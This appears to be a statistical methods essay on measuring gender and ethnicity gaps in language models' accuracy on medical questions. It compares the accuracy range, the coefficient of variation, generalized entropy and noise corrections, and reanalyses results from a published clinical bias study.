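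Squaring the deviations gives extra weight to groups far from the mean. In the running example, the male variant is 1.17 points from the mean and contributes 63% of the sum of squares. Like the range, the CV has no sign, so it doesn't show which patients get worse answers.

The CV also differs from the range because it is divided by the mean. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) sets out the usual distinction between relative and absolute measures of inequality. A relative measure stays the same when every value changes in the same proportion, and an absolute measure stays the same when every value changes by the same amount. The CV is relative, while the standard deviation and the range are absolute. Accuracies of 30%, 29% and 28% have a standard deviation of 1 point, as do accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%, but the CV falls from 3.4% for the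 first set to 1.1% for the second. A model that improves by 60 points for every group therefore gets a much better CV, even though the gaps between groups are unchanged.

### The generalized entropy index

Fairness software often uses the generalized entropy index, which is closely related to the CV and was developed by economists to measure income inequality. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) collected the formulas that researchers and software tools use to summarise a model's performance over many groups, and sorted them into those that use extreme values, such as the range, and those that use the variability of all the groups. Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit uses the highest and lowest values, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT use the generalized entropy index. The two numbers in the clinical study correspond to these two established practices.

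The index has a parameter α, which controls how much weight goes to groups far above the mean. For any α other than 0 or 1,

GE(α) = 1 / (G α (α − 1)) × Σ [ (a_g / ā)^α − 1 ]

With α = 2, the fraction in front becomes 1/(2G), and the index is half the average of (a_g/ā)² − 1. The average of the squared accuracies exceeds the square of the average by the population variance, which is the square of the population standard deviation. The index therefore reduces to

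GE(2) = ½ × (population standard deviation / ā)²

or half the squared CV in its population version. In the running example, that is 0.0146²/2, or about 0.0001.

For a fixed number of groups, GE(2) puts models in the same order as the CV, because squaring and halving positive numbers doesn't change their order. It does change the apparent size of the differences, since a model with twice the CV has four times the GE(2). GE(2) values are also very small, and Lum and colleagues warn that people can overlook disparities when a measure's scale is too small to tell different situations apart. A CV of 1.8% is easier to interpret than a GE(2) of 0.0001. But both formulas divide by the mean accuracy, so both have the problem described next.

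### Accuracy and error rates give opposite answers

A model that is right 95% of the time is wrong 5% of the time, and a researcher could report either figure. The standard deviation is the same for both, because subtracting every accuracy from 100 only reverses the sign of each distance from the mean. The mean is not the same, so the CV changes. Here are two invented models, each with a standard deviation of exactly 1 point:

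| Model | Accuracies | CV of accuracies | Error rates | CV of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95%, 94%, 93% | 1.1% | 5%, 6%, 7% | 16.7% |
| Weak | 45%, 44%, 43% | 2.3% | 55%, 56%, 57% | 1.8% |

The strong model has half the weak model's CV when the CV is computed from accuracy, so it looks more even across groups. But computing the CV from the error rates for the same answers makes it look less even, with nine times the weak model's CV.

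A simple formula connects the two CVs, and Permanyer and colleagues give it for any quantity with a lower and an upper limit. For percentages it is

CV of error rates = CV of accuracies × ā / (100 − ā)

The CV of accuracy and the CV of the error rates are equal when the mean accuracy is 50%. At 90% the CV of the error rates is nine times as large, and at 99% it is 99 times as large. For GPT-4o in the running example the factor is 58.17/41.83 = 1.39, so the CV is 1.79% for accuracy and 2.49% for the error rates. The clinical study's accuracies run from about 40% to 71%, so the factor stays between roughly 0.7 and 2.4. The choice between the two measures would matter far more for models that get nearly everything right.

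### The same problem in health economics

Health economists met this problem two decades earlier. Many of the quantities they study are bounded, meaning they have a fixed minimum and maximum. A vaccination rate, for instance, lies between 0% and 100%, and can equally be reported as the share of children without the vaccine. Health economists call the measure of the good outcome the attainment and the measure of the bad outcome the shortfall.

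In *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues (2002) compared inequality in Sweden and Australia using real data from the eight scales of a health questionnaire, the SF-36. They used the concentration index, which measures how far good health is concentrated among people with higher incomes and, like the CV, is a relative measure. When they converted the health scores into scores for ill health, the order of the two countries by inequality reversed on two of the eight scales. With an absolute version of the index, the order did not change.

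Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, looked for measures without this defect and derived two, one from the family of the CV. Lambert and Zheng (2010) explain in slides for a talk that this one is the variance, so the repair is to remove the division by the mean. Erreygers required a measure to give the same value for attainments and shortfalls. Lambert and Zheng thought this might be too strict and required only the same ranking, so that if country A has more unequal attainments than country B, it also has more unequal shortfalls.

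*On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality* (Lambert and Zheng, 2011) showed that no relative measure meets even this weaker condition. With two groups, for example, any relative measure must give accuracies of 40% and 44% the same score as 80% and 88%, because the second pair is double the first. But the error rates are 60% and 56% for the first pair and 20% and 12% for the second, which are more unequal in relative terms. Replacing the CV with the generalized entropy index doesn't help, because that index is also a relative measure. Among measures that split overall inequality into a part within subgroups and a part between them, Lambert and Zheng found that only the variance meets the condition.

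Permanyer and colleagues later proved that any measure that always ranks attainments and shortfalls the same way must also give them the same value, so the weaker condition is equivalent to the stronger one.

*Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* accepts only part of this condition. It treats as a basic requirement of rationality that the measure for attainments should rank cases the same way as the measure for shortfalls, but considers the requirement that both measures use the same formula overly demanding. Without that second requirement, relative measures are allowed again. For accuracies, this would mean dividing the standard deviation by the mean accuracy even when the data are error rates, so that the strong model above scores 1.1% either way. Dividing by the mean error rate every time would be equally consistent, but the strong model would then always score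 16.7%. The argument therefore removes the contradiction but gives no basis for choosing between the two means.

### Allowing for the limits

Permanyer and colleagues propose a third option, dividing the standard deviation by the largest value it could have at the same mean. For percentages, the extreme case is a set of groups in which some have an accuracy of 100% and the rest have 0%. This leads to

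normalised standard deviation = population standard deviation / √( ā (100 − ā) )

The formula gives the same result for accuracies and error rates, since exchanging ā and 100 − ā leaves it unchanged. It gives 3.4% for the strong model and 1.6% for the weak one. The strong model is rated less even because its accuracies have so little room to differ.

In their data on child survival in 201 countries, the trend in variation between countries depended on the measure used. The average share of children who survived to the age of five rose from 80% in 1950 to 97% in 2015, and both the standard deviation and the CV fell throughout. The normalised measure stayed about level until nearly 1990, so until then the other two fell no more than expected from the rise in the average. For hepatitis B, average vaccination coverage rose from 4% in 1990 to 88% in 2012. The standard deviation between countries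 rose and then fell, the CV fell throughout, and the normalised measure was stable at first and then fell.

The CV of accuracies should fall as language models improve, because its maximum possible value falls as mean accuracy rises. When the CV is calculated with the population standard deviation, that maximum is √((100 − ā)/ā), where ā is the mean accuracy in percent. This is 100% at a mean accuracy of 50%, 33% at 90% and 14% at 98%. A falling CV over successive generations of a model would therefore be weak evidence that its developers had made it fairer.

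The normalised measure also has a weakness when applied to paired questions. It compares each model with one that gets everything right for some genders and everything wrong for others, while the gaps these tests find are only one or two points. A score of 3.4% of that extreme doesn't mean much by itself. The measure is more useful for comparing models with different accuracies than for judging a single model.

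### Guessing already earns 25%

Dividing by the mean also assumes that zero is the natural starting point of the scale, as it is for height. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a higher starting point, because a model with no medical knowledge would still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing.

In the gender-only test, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 42.0% for neutral, 43.0% for female and 42.0% for male variants. The standard deviation is 0.58 points and the mean is 42.33%, which gives a CV of 1.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 17, 18 and 17 points. The standard deviation is unchanged, but the mean falls to 17.33, so the CV rises to 3.3%. In general, the correction multiplies the CV by ā/(ā − 25), where ā is the mean accuracy in percent, and this factor is largest for the weakest models. GPT-4o's CV rises only from 1.8% to 3.1%, so after the correction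 GPT-4o is the more even of the two models.

The same correction can be written as an estimate of the share of questions a model answers correctly without guessing. Suppose this share is k and the model picks one of the four options at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 25%)/75%. For GPT-3.5 this gives 22.7%, 24.0% and 22.7%. The CV is again 3.3%, because dividing all three values by 75% doesn't change it.

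The floor, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 10% with ten options and 50% with two. A model with a mean accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of 1 point has an ordinary CV of 1.7% regardless of the number of options. If the standard deviation is instead divided by the accuracy above the floor, the CV is 2.0% with ten options, 2.9% with four and 10% with two. Ordinary CVs from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable, even at the same accuracy.

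The correction is only rough, because an unsure model may rule out two options and choose between the others, or favour a particular letter, instead of guessing at random. The corrected CV also becomes useless when mean accuracy is close to chance. For example, a mean accuracy of 26% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point give a corrected CV of 100%.

Using error rates avoids this difficulty, because correcting for guessing doesn't change their CV. In the same simple model, the share of questions whose answer the language model doesn't know is 1 − k, which equals the error rate divided by 75%. Dividing by a constant leaves the CV unchanged, so for GPT-3.5 it is 1.0% with or without the correction.

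### The case for a relative measure

Dividing by the mean makes most sense when accuracy is very low and guessing doesn't help, as on a hard test with open questions. Suppose a model answers 4% of the questions correctly for women and 2% for men on one test, and 59% and 57% on another. The gap is 2 percentage points on both tests, but on the first, women get a correct answer twice as often as men. The CV reflects this difference, since it is 47% for the first pair and 2.4% for the second.

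A relative measure can also suit a comparison between an easy and a hard test. Suppose a model loses one in thirty of its correct answers whenever the patient is a man. If it scores 60% for women on the easy test and 30% on the hard one, it scores 58% and 29% for men. The gap halves from 2 points to 1, although the model loses the same share of its correct answers on both tests. The CV is 2.4% both times. It would be the right measure of gender bias if the bias removed a fixed share of correct answers in this way.

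Nobody knows whether the patient's gender changes a model's accuracy in proportion to that accuracy. It might add errors in proportion to the errors the model already makes, and then the CV of the error rates would be stable. It might also affect a fixed number of borderline questions, and then the plain gap in accuracy would be stable. Three accuracies from a single test aren't enough to tell which of these is true. Someone could run one model on sets of questions of different difficulty and check which measure stays constant.

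Neither of the original reasons for using the CV applies to accuracy. The CV allows comparison between measurements in different units, but accuracies are all percentages already. Pearson also expected larger bodies to vary more, whereas accuracies have less room to vary as they rise above 50%. If one divides the standard deviation at all, there is a good argument for dividing it by the error rate, because the wrong answers are the ones that could harm a patient.

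Reviews of health inequality research typically recommend reporting both an absolute and a relative measure, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, although many studies still give only a relative one. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* adds that comparisons of relative inequality between two situations should define the health state the same way in both. For a language model, the simplest way to follow this advice is to publish the mean accuracy and the standard deviation in percentage points. With GPT-4o's mean of 58.17% and standard deviation of 1.04 points, a reader can calculate the CV of the accuracies, the error rates or the accuracy above the guessing floor.

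## When the two measures rank models differently

The accuracy range and the CV are calculated from the same few accuracies, which limits how much they can disagree. For a given range, the standard deviation can vary only within limits, and the CV is that standard deviation divided by the mean. The two measures can therefore rank two models in opposite orders either because the models' mean accuracies differ or because their middle groups sit at different points between the highest and lowest accuracy. With three gender variants, the difference in means causes most of these reversals.

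### How tightly the range fixes the standard deviation

The link is easiest to see if the standard deviation is written in terms of the gaps between pairs of groups instead of distances from the mean. *Characterizations of the Normal Distribution via the Independence of the Sample Mean* (2021) gives the identity needed for this. For G groups,

s² = Σ (a_g − a_h)² / ( G (G − 1) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of groups and counts each pair once.

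With two groups there is only one pair, and its gap is the range R. So s² = R²/2, and the standard deviation is R/√2, or about 0.707 times the range. If a test compares only men and women, the standard deviation gives no information beyond the range.

With three groups there are three pairs. The highest and lowest groups are R apart, and the middle group divides that distance into x and R − x, which gives

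s² = ( R² + x² + (R − x)² ) / 6

This is smallest when the middle group lies exactly halfway, where s = 0.50R. It is largest when the middle group ties with the highest or the lowest, where s = R/√3, or 0.577R. If d is the middle group's distance from the halfway point, the formula simplifies to

s² = R²/4 + d²/3

Sharma (2017), in *Remark On Variance Bounds*, reaches an equivalent result by splitting the variance into three parts, for the two extreme values, the remaining values and the distance between the two sets. In the running example, GPT-4o's range is 2.00 points and the halfway point is 58.0%. The middle value is the female accuracy of 58.5%, which is 0.5 points above the halfway point, so d is 0.5 and s is √(1 + 0.083) = 1.04 points, as before.

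The band widens with more groups. The smallest possible standard deviation is R/√(2(G − 1)), which occurs when every group except the highest and lowest has an accuracy halfway between those two. Sharma traces this bound to a 1918 paper by Nagy on the roots of equations. For an even number of groups, the largest standard deviation occurs when half have the highest accuracy and half the lowest. Joarder and Laradji, in *Algebraic Inequalities for Measures of Dispersion*, give the upper bound as (R/2)√(G/(G − 1)). This is exact for an even number of groups, but three groups cannot split into equal halves, so their standard deviation cannot reach the 0.612R that the formula gives. For an odd number of groups, the exact maximum is (R/2)√((G + 1)/G).

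| Number of groups | Smallest s | Largest s | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707R | 0.707R | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.500R | 0.577R | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.316R | 0.548R | 1.73 |
| 9 | 0.250R | 0.527R | 2.11 |

The last column limits how much the in-between groups can do by themselves. Suppose model A has the larger range but the smaller CV. If f is each model's standard deviation divided by its range, this requires

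R_A / R_B < (f_B / f_A) × (ā_A / ā_B)

With three groups, f_B/f_A is at most 1.15, so the measures can rank two models with the same mean differently only if the models' ranges are within about 15% of each other. For example, accuracies of 58%, 60% and 62% have the same mean, 60%, as accuracies of 57.6%, 61.2% and 61.2%. The first set has a larger range (4.0 points versus 3.6) but a smaller CV (3.3% versus 3.5%).

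The means can differ much more. In the clinical study's comparison of prompts, they range from 40.3% to 70.7%, a ratio of 1.75.

With three groups, the mean and the range determine the CV to within about 7% either way, so the CV adds little information beyond them. At a mean of 50%, the CV in percent is between 1.00 and 1.15 times the range in percentage points, which is why the two published numbers are often similar. At a mean of 70%, it is between 0.71 and 0.82 times the range.

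### Eight models and three prompts

Benkirane and colleagues compared the prompts on 2,200 questions, which they made by varying gender and ethnicity in 140 original cases from surgery, paediatrics, neurology, psychiatry and ophthalmology. The baseline prompt asks only for an answer and an explanation. The debiasing prompt adds a request to avoid bias and gender stereotyping. The third prompt also tells the model to consider, before answering, how the patient's background and possible biases might affect its decision.

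The table gives the published "Equality of Odds" (EO), in points, followed by the CV in percent. Haiku and Sonnet are Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Mean accuracy, baseline | Baseline: EO / CV | Debiasing: EO / CV | Debiasing with reasoning: EO / CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 70.7% | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.3% | 0.65 / 0.87 | 1.30 / 1.53 | 0.17 / 0.21 |
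| Llama 3.1 | 59.8% | 1.04 / 0.96 | 1.79 / 1.66 | 2.43 / 2.18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 1.40 / 1.36 | 1.33 / 1.30 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 2.03 / 1.66 | 1.11 / 0.94 | 2.08 / 1.77 |
| Gemini | 46.3% | 2.29 / 2.49 | 2.95 / 3.20 | 2.65 / 2.85 |
| Llama 3 | 55.6% | 2.33 / 2.12 | 1.26 / 1.19 | 2.52 / 2.33 |
| Haiku | 43.8% | 3.13 / 3.60 | 1.08 / 1.44 | 1.32 / 1.59 |

Within every model, the two measures put the three prompts in the same order, so the choice of measure doesn't affect whether a prompt appears to have made the model more even. Compared with the baseline, the debiasing prompt narrowed the spread on both measures for four models and widened it for the other four. Adding the reasoning step narrowed the spread relative to the baseline for three models and widened it for five.

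The two measures agree here partly by luck. GPT-4o's range is 2.03 points with the baseline prompt and 2.08 with the reasoning prompt, while its mean accuracy rises from 61.9% to 64.7%. Dividing each range by its mean gives 3.28% and 3.21%, which reverses the order. The CVs keep the original order only because the neutral and female accuracies are nearly equal under the reasoning prompt, at 63.97% and 64.10%, which puts the standard deviation near the maximum possible for that range. GPT-4 Turbo's baseline and debiasing prompts are just as close, and the position of the middle group again prevents a reversal.

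Between models, the order can reverse. GPT-4 Turbo with the baseline prompt has a range of 1.40 points, and Haiku with the debiasing prompt has one of 1.08, so Haiku looks more even. But their CVs are 1.36 and 1.44, so GPT-4 Turbo looks more even. Recalculating from the accuracies shows where the reversal comes from:

| | GPT-4 Turbo, baseline | Haiku, debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Male, female, neutral | 56.48%, 57.88%, 56.60% | 42.18%, 42.24%, 43.26% |
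| Range | 1.40 points | 1.08 points |
| Standard deviation | 0.78 points | 0.61 points |
| Mean | 56.99% | 42.56% |
| CV of accuracies | 1.36% | 1.43% |
| CV of error rates | 1.80% | 1.06% |

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracies across the gender variants are further apart than Haiku's, whether measured by the range or the standard deviation. It ranks as more equal than Haiku only when the standard deviation is divided by mean accuracy, because its mean accuracy is a third higher. Dividing by the mean error rate instead puts Haiku ahead again and makes the difference between the models larger.

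EO and CV rarely rank two models in opposite orders. The 24 combinations of model and prompt form 252 pairs in which the models differ, and the published EO and CV values reverse the order of 15 of them (6%). On the baseline prompt, only Llama 3 and Gemini are reversed, and on the reasoning prompt no pairs are. The debiasing prompt produces more reversals, mostly because of Haiku, which is the second most even of the eight models by EO but only the fifth by CV.

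Ranking the same pairs by standard deviation, without dividing by the mean, separates the two causes. Standard deviation orders only three of the 252 pairs differently from the range, and 13 of the 15 reversals disappear. In all 13, the less accurate model has the smaller range but the larger CV. That model is always GPT-3.5, Haiku or Gemini, the three with mean accuracies below 50%.

One of the two remaining reversals is due entirely to the accuracy of the middle group. Llama 3.1 with the baseline prompt has a range of 1.04 points, slightly below the 1.11 of GPT-4o with the debiasing prompt. But Llama 3.1's neutral accuracy is almost equal to its female accuracy, while GPT-4o's middle accuracy is about halfway between its highest and lowest. Llama 3.1 therefore has the larger standard deviation, 0.59 points against 0.56, and the larger CV, even though its mean is slightly higher. In the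 other reversal, between Haiku and GPT-4o, both with the debiasing prompt, the middle group's accuracy is enough to reverse the order, and the difference in means widens the gap between the CVs.

All 15 reversals involve models whose ranges differ by less than half a point. When models are further apart, the choice of measure hardly affects their ranking. *FairMedQA* (2025), a newer benchmark tested on 12 models, reports an accuracy disparity of 3 points for GPT-5, the least biased, and over 19 points for the most biased. Even if these disparities were ranges over nine groups, the CV could reverse the order only if the most biased model were about three times as accurate as GPT-5.

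### Nine groups with the same range

The in-between groups have more influence in the test with nine combinations of gender and ethnicity. The range cannot rank the three models there, because it is 5.56 points for all of them, but their published CVs are 3.39 for GPT-3.5, 3.24 for GPT-4o and 2.36 for GPT-4 Turbo. Converting the accuracies back to numbers of correct answers makes the pattern easier to see:

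| Patient | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, female | 38 | 48 | 51 |
| Asian, male | 37 | 49 | 50 |
| Asian, neutral | 35 | 51 | 54 |
| Black, female | 36 | 48 | 51 |
| Black, male | 36 | 49 | 51 |
| Black, neutral | 36 | 48 | 50 |
| White, female | 35 | 52 | 51 |
| White, male | 37 | 50 | 51 |
| White, neutral | 34 | 52 | 52 |
| **Range** | 5.56 points | 5.56 points | 5.56 points |
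| **Standard deviation** | 1.70 points | 2.30 points | 1.67 points |
| **Mean accuracy** | 50.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% |

GPT-3.5 has three groups exactly at the midpoint of its range, 36 correct answers. GPT-4o has only one of its nine groups at its midpoint of 50, and five at 48 or 49. GPT-4o's standard deviation is 0.41 times its range, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. The two ratios could not differ this much if each model had only three groups.

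GPT-4o's accuracies are therefore more spread out than GPT-3.5's, with a standard deviation 35% higher. But its mean accuracy is 38% higher, so its CV is slightly lower. The two CVs are almost equal if we use the 3.34 that the formula gives for GPT-4o instead of the published 3.24.

GPT-3.5's CV is 3.39 and GPT-4 Turbo's is 2.36, almost entirely because GPT-4 Turbo has a higher mean accuracy. Their ranges are identical and their standard deviations differ by only 0.03 points, so in percentage points the two models are about equally uneven across the nine groups. Anyone who read the CVs as a measure of bias would instead conclude that GPT-4 Turbo treats the groups much more evenly.

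A single unusual group can also strongly affect the CV, even though the CV uses every group. GPT-4 Turbo's 54 correct answers for Asian patients of unstated gender account for two thirds of the model's sum of squared deviations. Without that group, its standard deviation falls from 1.67 to 0.89 points and its CV from 2.35% to 1.26%. The range also halves, so neither measure is more robust here.

### Grouping the same answers differently

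Benkirane and colleagues also report this test by gender alone and by ethnicity alone. Each cell again gives EO followed by CV.

| Groups | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gender variants | 3.77 / 4.06 | 1.26 / 1.06 | 1.59 / 1.18 |
| Three ethnicities | 1.86 / 1.86 | 4.17 / 3.10 | 1.39 / 1.00 |
| Nine combinations | 5.56 / 3.39 | 5.56 / 3.24 | 5.56 / 2.36 |

GPT-4o performs the most evenly of the three models across genders and the least evenly across ethnicities, on both EO and CV. In this test, the choice of groups changes the ranking far more than the choice of measure does. GPT-4o's result by ethnicity comes mainly from its higher accuracy for white patients, which the comparison by gender doesn't show because it averages across ethnicities.

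Unlike the range, the standard deviation can also shrink when a group is split. Two groups with accuracies of 40% and 44% have a standard deviation of 2.83 points. Splitting each group into two halves with equal accuracy gives four groups, at 40%, 40%, 44% and 44%, with a standard deviation of 2.31 points. The CV falls from 6.7% to 5.5% although no answer has changed.

The first row of the table has a more serious problem, because it includes questions that are not paired. The nine combinations contain 9 × 72 = 648 questions, but the test had 720. The other 72 are the original cases, with no ethnicity added. The published gender gaps for all three models fit exactly if 36 of these originals concern men and 36 concern women, and if the study counted them in the male and female totals. For GPT-3.5, the numbers of correct answers are then:

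| Questions | Male | Female | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired variants | 110 of 216 | 109 of 216 | 105 of 216 |
| Original cases | 22 of 36 | 15 of 36 | none |
| Total | 132 of 252 | 124 of 252 | 105 of 216 |

The totals give accuracies of 52.4%, 49.2% and 48.6%, and so the published EO of 3.77. GPT-3.5 gets eight more answers right for men than for women, but seven of the eight come from the original cases, where the men and the women have different illnesses. On the paired variants alone, the male advantage falls from 3.17 points to 0.46, the EO from 3.77 to 2.31, and the CV from 4.06% to 2.45%. The model's apparently clear advantage for male patients is therefore mostly a difference in case mix, which a paired design is supposed to remove.

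After this correction, GPT-3.5 still performs the least evenly by gender of the three models, and GPT-4o the most evenly. The comparison of prompts may have the same flaw because its 2,200 questions include the 140 originals, though they are a smaller share of the total.

### Leaving out the neutral variant

Whether the fine-tuning experiment shows an improvement depends on which groups are compared. Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on 1,409 multiple-choice examples balanced across genders and ethnicities, then tested it on more recent cases. They report that the gender EO fell from 0.02 to 0.01.

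These figures are fractions, whereas the EO values in the other tables are percentage points. An EO of 0.02 here means about 2 points, the same size as GPT-4o's 2.00 in the running example and not a hundredth of it. Rounding to two decimals also makes the change look like a halving. The published gaps from the neutral variant allow a more precise calculation:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
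|---|---|---|
| Female minus neutral | +2.49 points | −2.49 points |
| Male minus neutral | +0.93 points | −3.49 points |
| Gap between male and female | 1.56 points | 1.00 point |
| Range over all three variants | 2.49 points | 3.49 points |
| Standard deviation over all three variants | 1.26 points | 1.80 points |
| Published gender EO | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The published EO values fit the gap between the male and female variants, which fell by about a third after fine-tuning. The value before fine-tuning also fits the range over all three variants, since 0.0249 rounds to 0.02, but the value after fine-tuning does not, since 0.0349 rounds to 0.03. Over all three variants, as calculated in the other experiments, EO rose by one percentage point after fine-tuning, and the standard deviation rose by 43%.

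The preprint lists only gaps for this experiment, not accuracies, so the mean needed to calculate the CV is unknown. But the CV over all three variants must have risen too, unless mean accuracy rose by at least 43%, for example from 55% to 79%.

Benkirane and colleagues interpret the lower EO as "more balanced performance across gender categories relative to the neutral case". "More balanced" is fair if it refers to men and women, but performance became less balanced relative to neutral. The gap between female and neutral stayed the same size and changed direction, and the gap between male and neutral grew from 0.93 to 3.49 points.

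The fine-tuning helped if the goal is for the model to answer equally well for men and women, since the gap between them narrowed. But if stating the patient's gender should make no difference, the comparison must include the neutral variant, and by that standard the model got worse. The gaps do not show whether fine-tuning raised accuracy on the neutral questions or lowered it on the others, which matters more to a patient than either measure.

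## How much of a measured gap is chance

The accuracy range and the CV cannot be negative, so when a model treats the groups alike, any chance difference between them raises both measures, whichever group it favours. Suppose a model is equally good on male and female patients, but chance puts the men 2 points ahead on half the tests and the women 2 points ahead on the other half. The signed difference averages zero across the tests. The accuracy range is 2 points on every test, so its average is also 2 points, even though the model treats the sexes alike.

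### The measures are too high on average

Lum and colleagues checked six summary measures for this problem: the highest accuracy minus the lowest (the accuracy range), the highest divided by the lowest, the largest distance of any group from the mean, the average distance from the mean, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, which is closely related to the CV.

One simulation study split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. It spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a lower limit and 90%, drew the results at random, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. All six measures came out too high on average, even when the lower limit was also 90%, which made the groups truly equal. The excess grew with the number of groups, because each group then had fewer people and a noisier result. A model could therefore look more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even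 if the true spread is the same.

For the variance, the excess has an exact formula:

average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of an accuracy a measured on n questions is a(1 − a)/n. In one example, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true performance of 80%. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the groups' measured performance has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points even though their true performance is the same. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran introduced a correction for this, which is to subtract the estimated sampling variance from the observed variance between groups and report zero if the result is negative.

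The correction gives a good single estimate but not a good interval around it. A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws a new data set of the same size from the existing results, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. After many repeats, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. But each new data set contains chance variation from both the original sample and the redrawing, so Lum and colleagues subtract the sampling variance roughly twice, which they call the double-corrected estimator. The table gives the share of their 95% intervals that contained the true variance.

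| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the ordinary intervals never included the true value of zero. A bootstrap interval around a published range or CV would also exclude zero in that case.

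The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and compared its true positive rate across five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up 0.1% of the test set. Without a correction, the intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, strongly suggesting a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

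### Paired questions need a smaller correction

The formula assumes that the groups are independent, as when each contains different people. In a paired test, all three groups use the same cases, so an easy set raises all three accuracies together and sampling variance contributes less to the gaps.

The previous section wrote the variance in terms of the gaps between pairs of groups. Chance adds to the average squared gap between groups g and h an amount equal to

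sampling variance of g + sampling variance of h − 2 × covariance of g and h

where the covariance measures how far the two accuracies rise and fall together. Averaging over all the pairs and halving gives

average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance − average covariance

If the groups are independent, the covariance is zero and the formula matches that of Lum and colleagues. If the groups share questions, the covariance is large, so subtracting the whole sampling variance removes too much.

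Suppose a model's accuracies on three variants of the same 200 cases are 59%, 57% and 55%. Their variance is 4 squared percentage points. The correction for independent groups subtracts about 12, which reduces the estimated variance to zero. If one answer in twenty changes between right and wrong from any variant to another, the right amount to subtract is about 1.2. That leaves 2.8, or a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

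### The 200-case test

GPT-4o's reported range of 2.00 points is four questions out of 200. If each variant had its own 200 cases, an accuracy near 58% would have a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of √(0.582 × 0.418/200), or 3.5 points. The range of three independent values from a bell curve averages 1.69 standard errors, so chance alone would then produce an average range of about 5.9 points, nearly three times the reported one.

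The cases were paired, however, so the chance variation in the gap depends on how many answers flipped, which the published totals don't show. Suppose that 5% of answers, or 10 out of 200, flip between any two variants, and that each flip is equally likely to go either way. The gap between two variants then has a standard error of √(0.05/200), or 1.58 points. Dividing by √2 gives the 1.12 points of noise that each accuracy contributes separately, and multiplying that by 1.69 gives an average range of 1.9 points. The standard deviation of the accuracies averages 0.99 points, so the CV is about 1.7%. The reported range is 2.00 points and the reported CV is 1.76%.

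| Assumption about the 200 cases | Average range from chance | Average CV from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of answers flip | 1.2 points | 1.1% |
| 5% flip | 1.9 points | 1.7% |
| 10% flip | 2.7 points | 2.4% |
| Each variant has its own cases | 5.9 points | 5.3% |

At a flip rate of 5%, a model with no gender gap would produce a range of 2 points or more about half the time. The other two models in the test had ranges of 1.00 and 0.50, both smaller than chance would give on average.

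The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that every pair of variants has the same flip rate. The 5% flip rate is a guess, but a plausible one. Yang and colleagues' gender edits changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, but some of those changes may have been from one wrong option to another, which is not a flip. If the spread across the nine groups of gender and ethnicity was pure chance, the flip rates would be about 4% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo and 8% for GPT-4o.

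### What chance means at temperature 0

Benkirane and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so repeating the test should give nearly the same answers. If only these questions matter, the gap is a fixed quantity and needs no statistical test, according to Kotawala (2026) in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. But if the questions stand for a wider set, the gap depends partly on which ones were chosen. Another 200 cases from the same journal would contain different flips, and the gap could shrink or change sign.

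Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and ask evaluators to state which one they mean, because each has its own uncertainty. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the one that matters for a claim that a model is biased. But it covers only cases like those in the test, and published puzzles from oncology, psychiatry and surgery are not a random sample of patients.

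A low temperature doesn't remove this kind of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, a model takes a true/false test, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At the normal temperature, a researcher can ask each question many times and average the scores, which brings the variance per question down towards 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if that probability was above one half, and always incorrectly otherwise. The variance is then 1/4, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce it.

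### McNemar's test for two variants

McNemar's test compares two variants using only the questions that flip. If gender makes no difference, a flip is as likely to favour one variant as the other. The test gives the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 5%.

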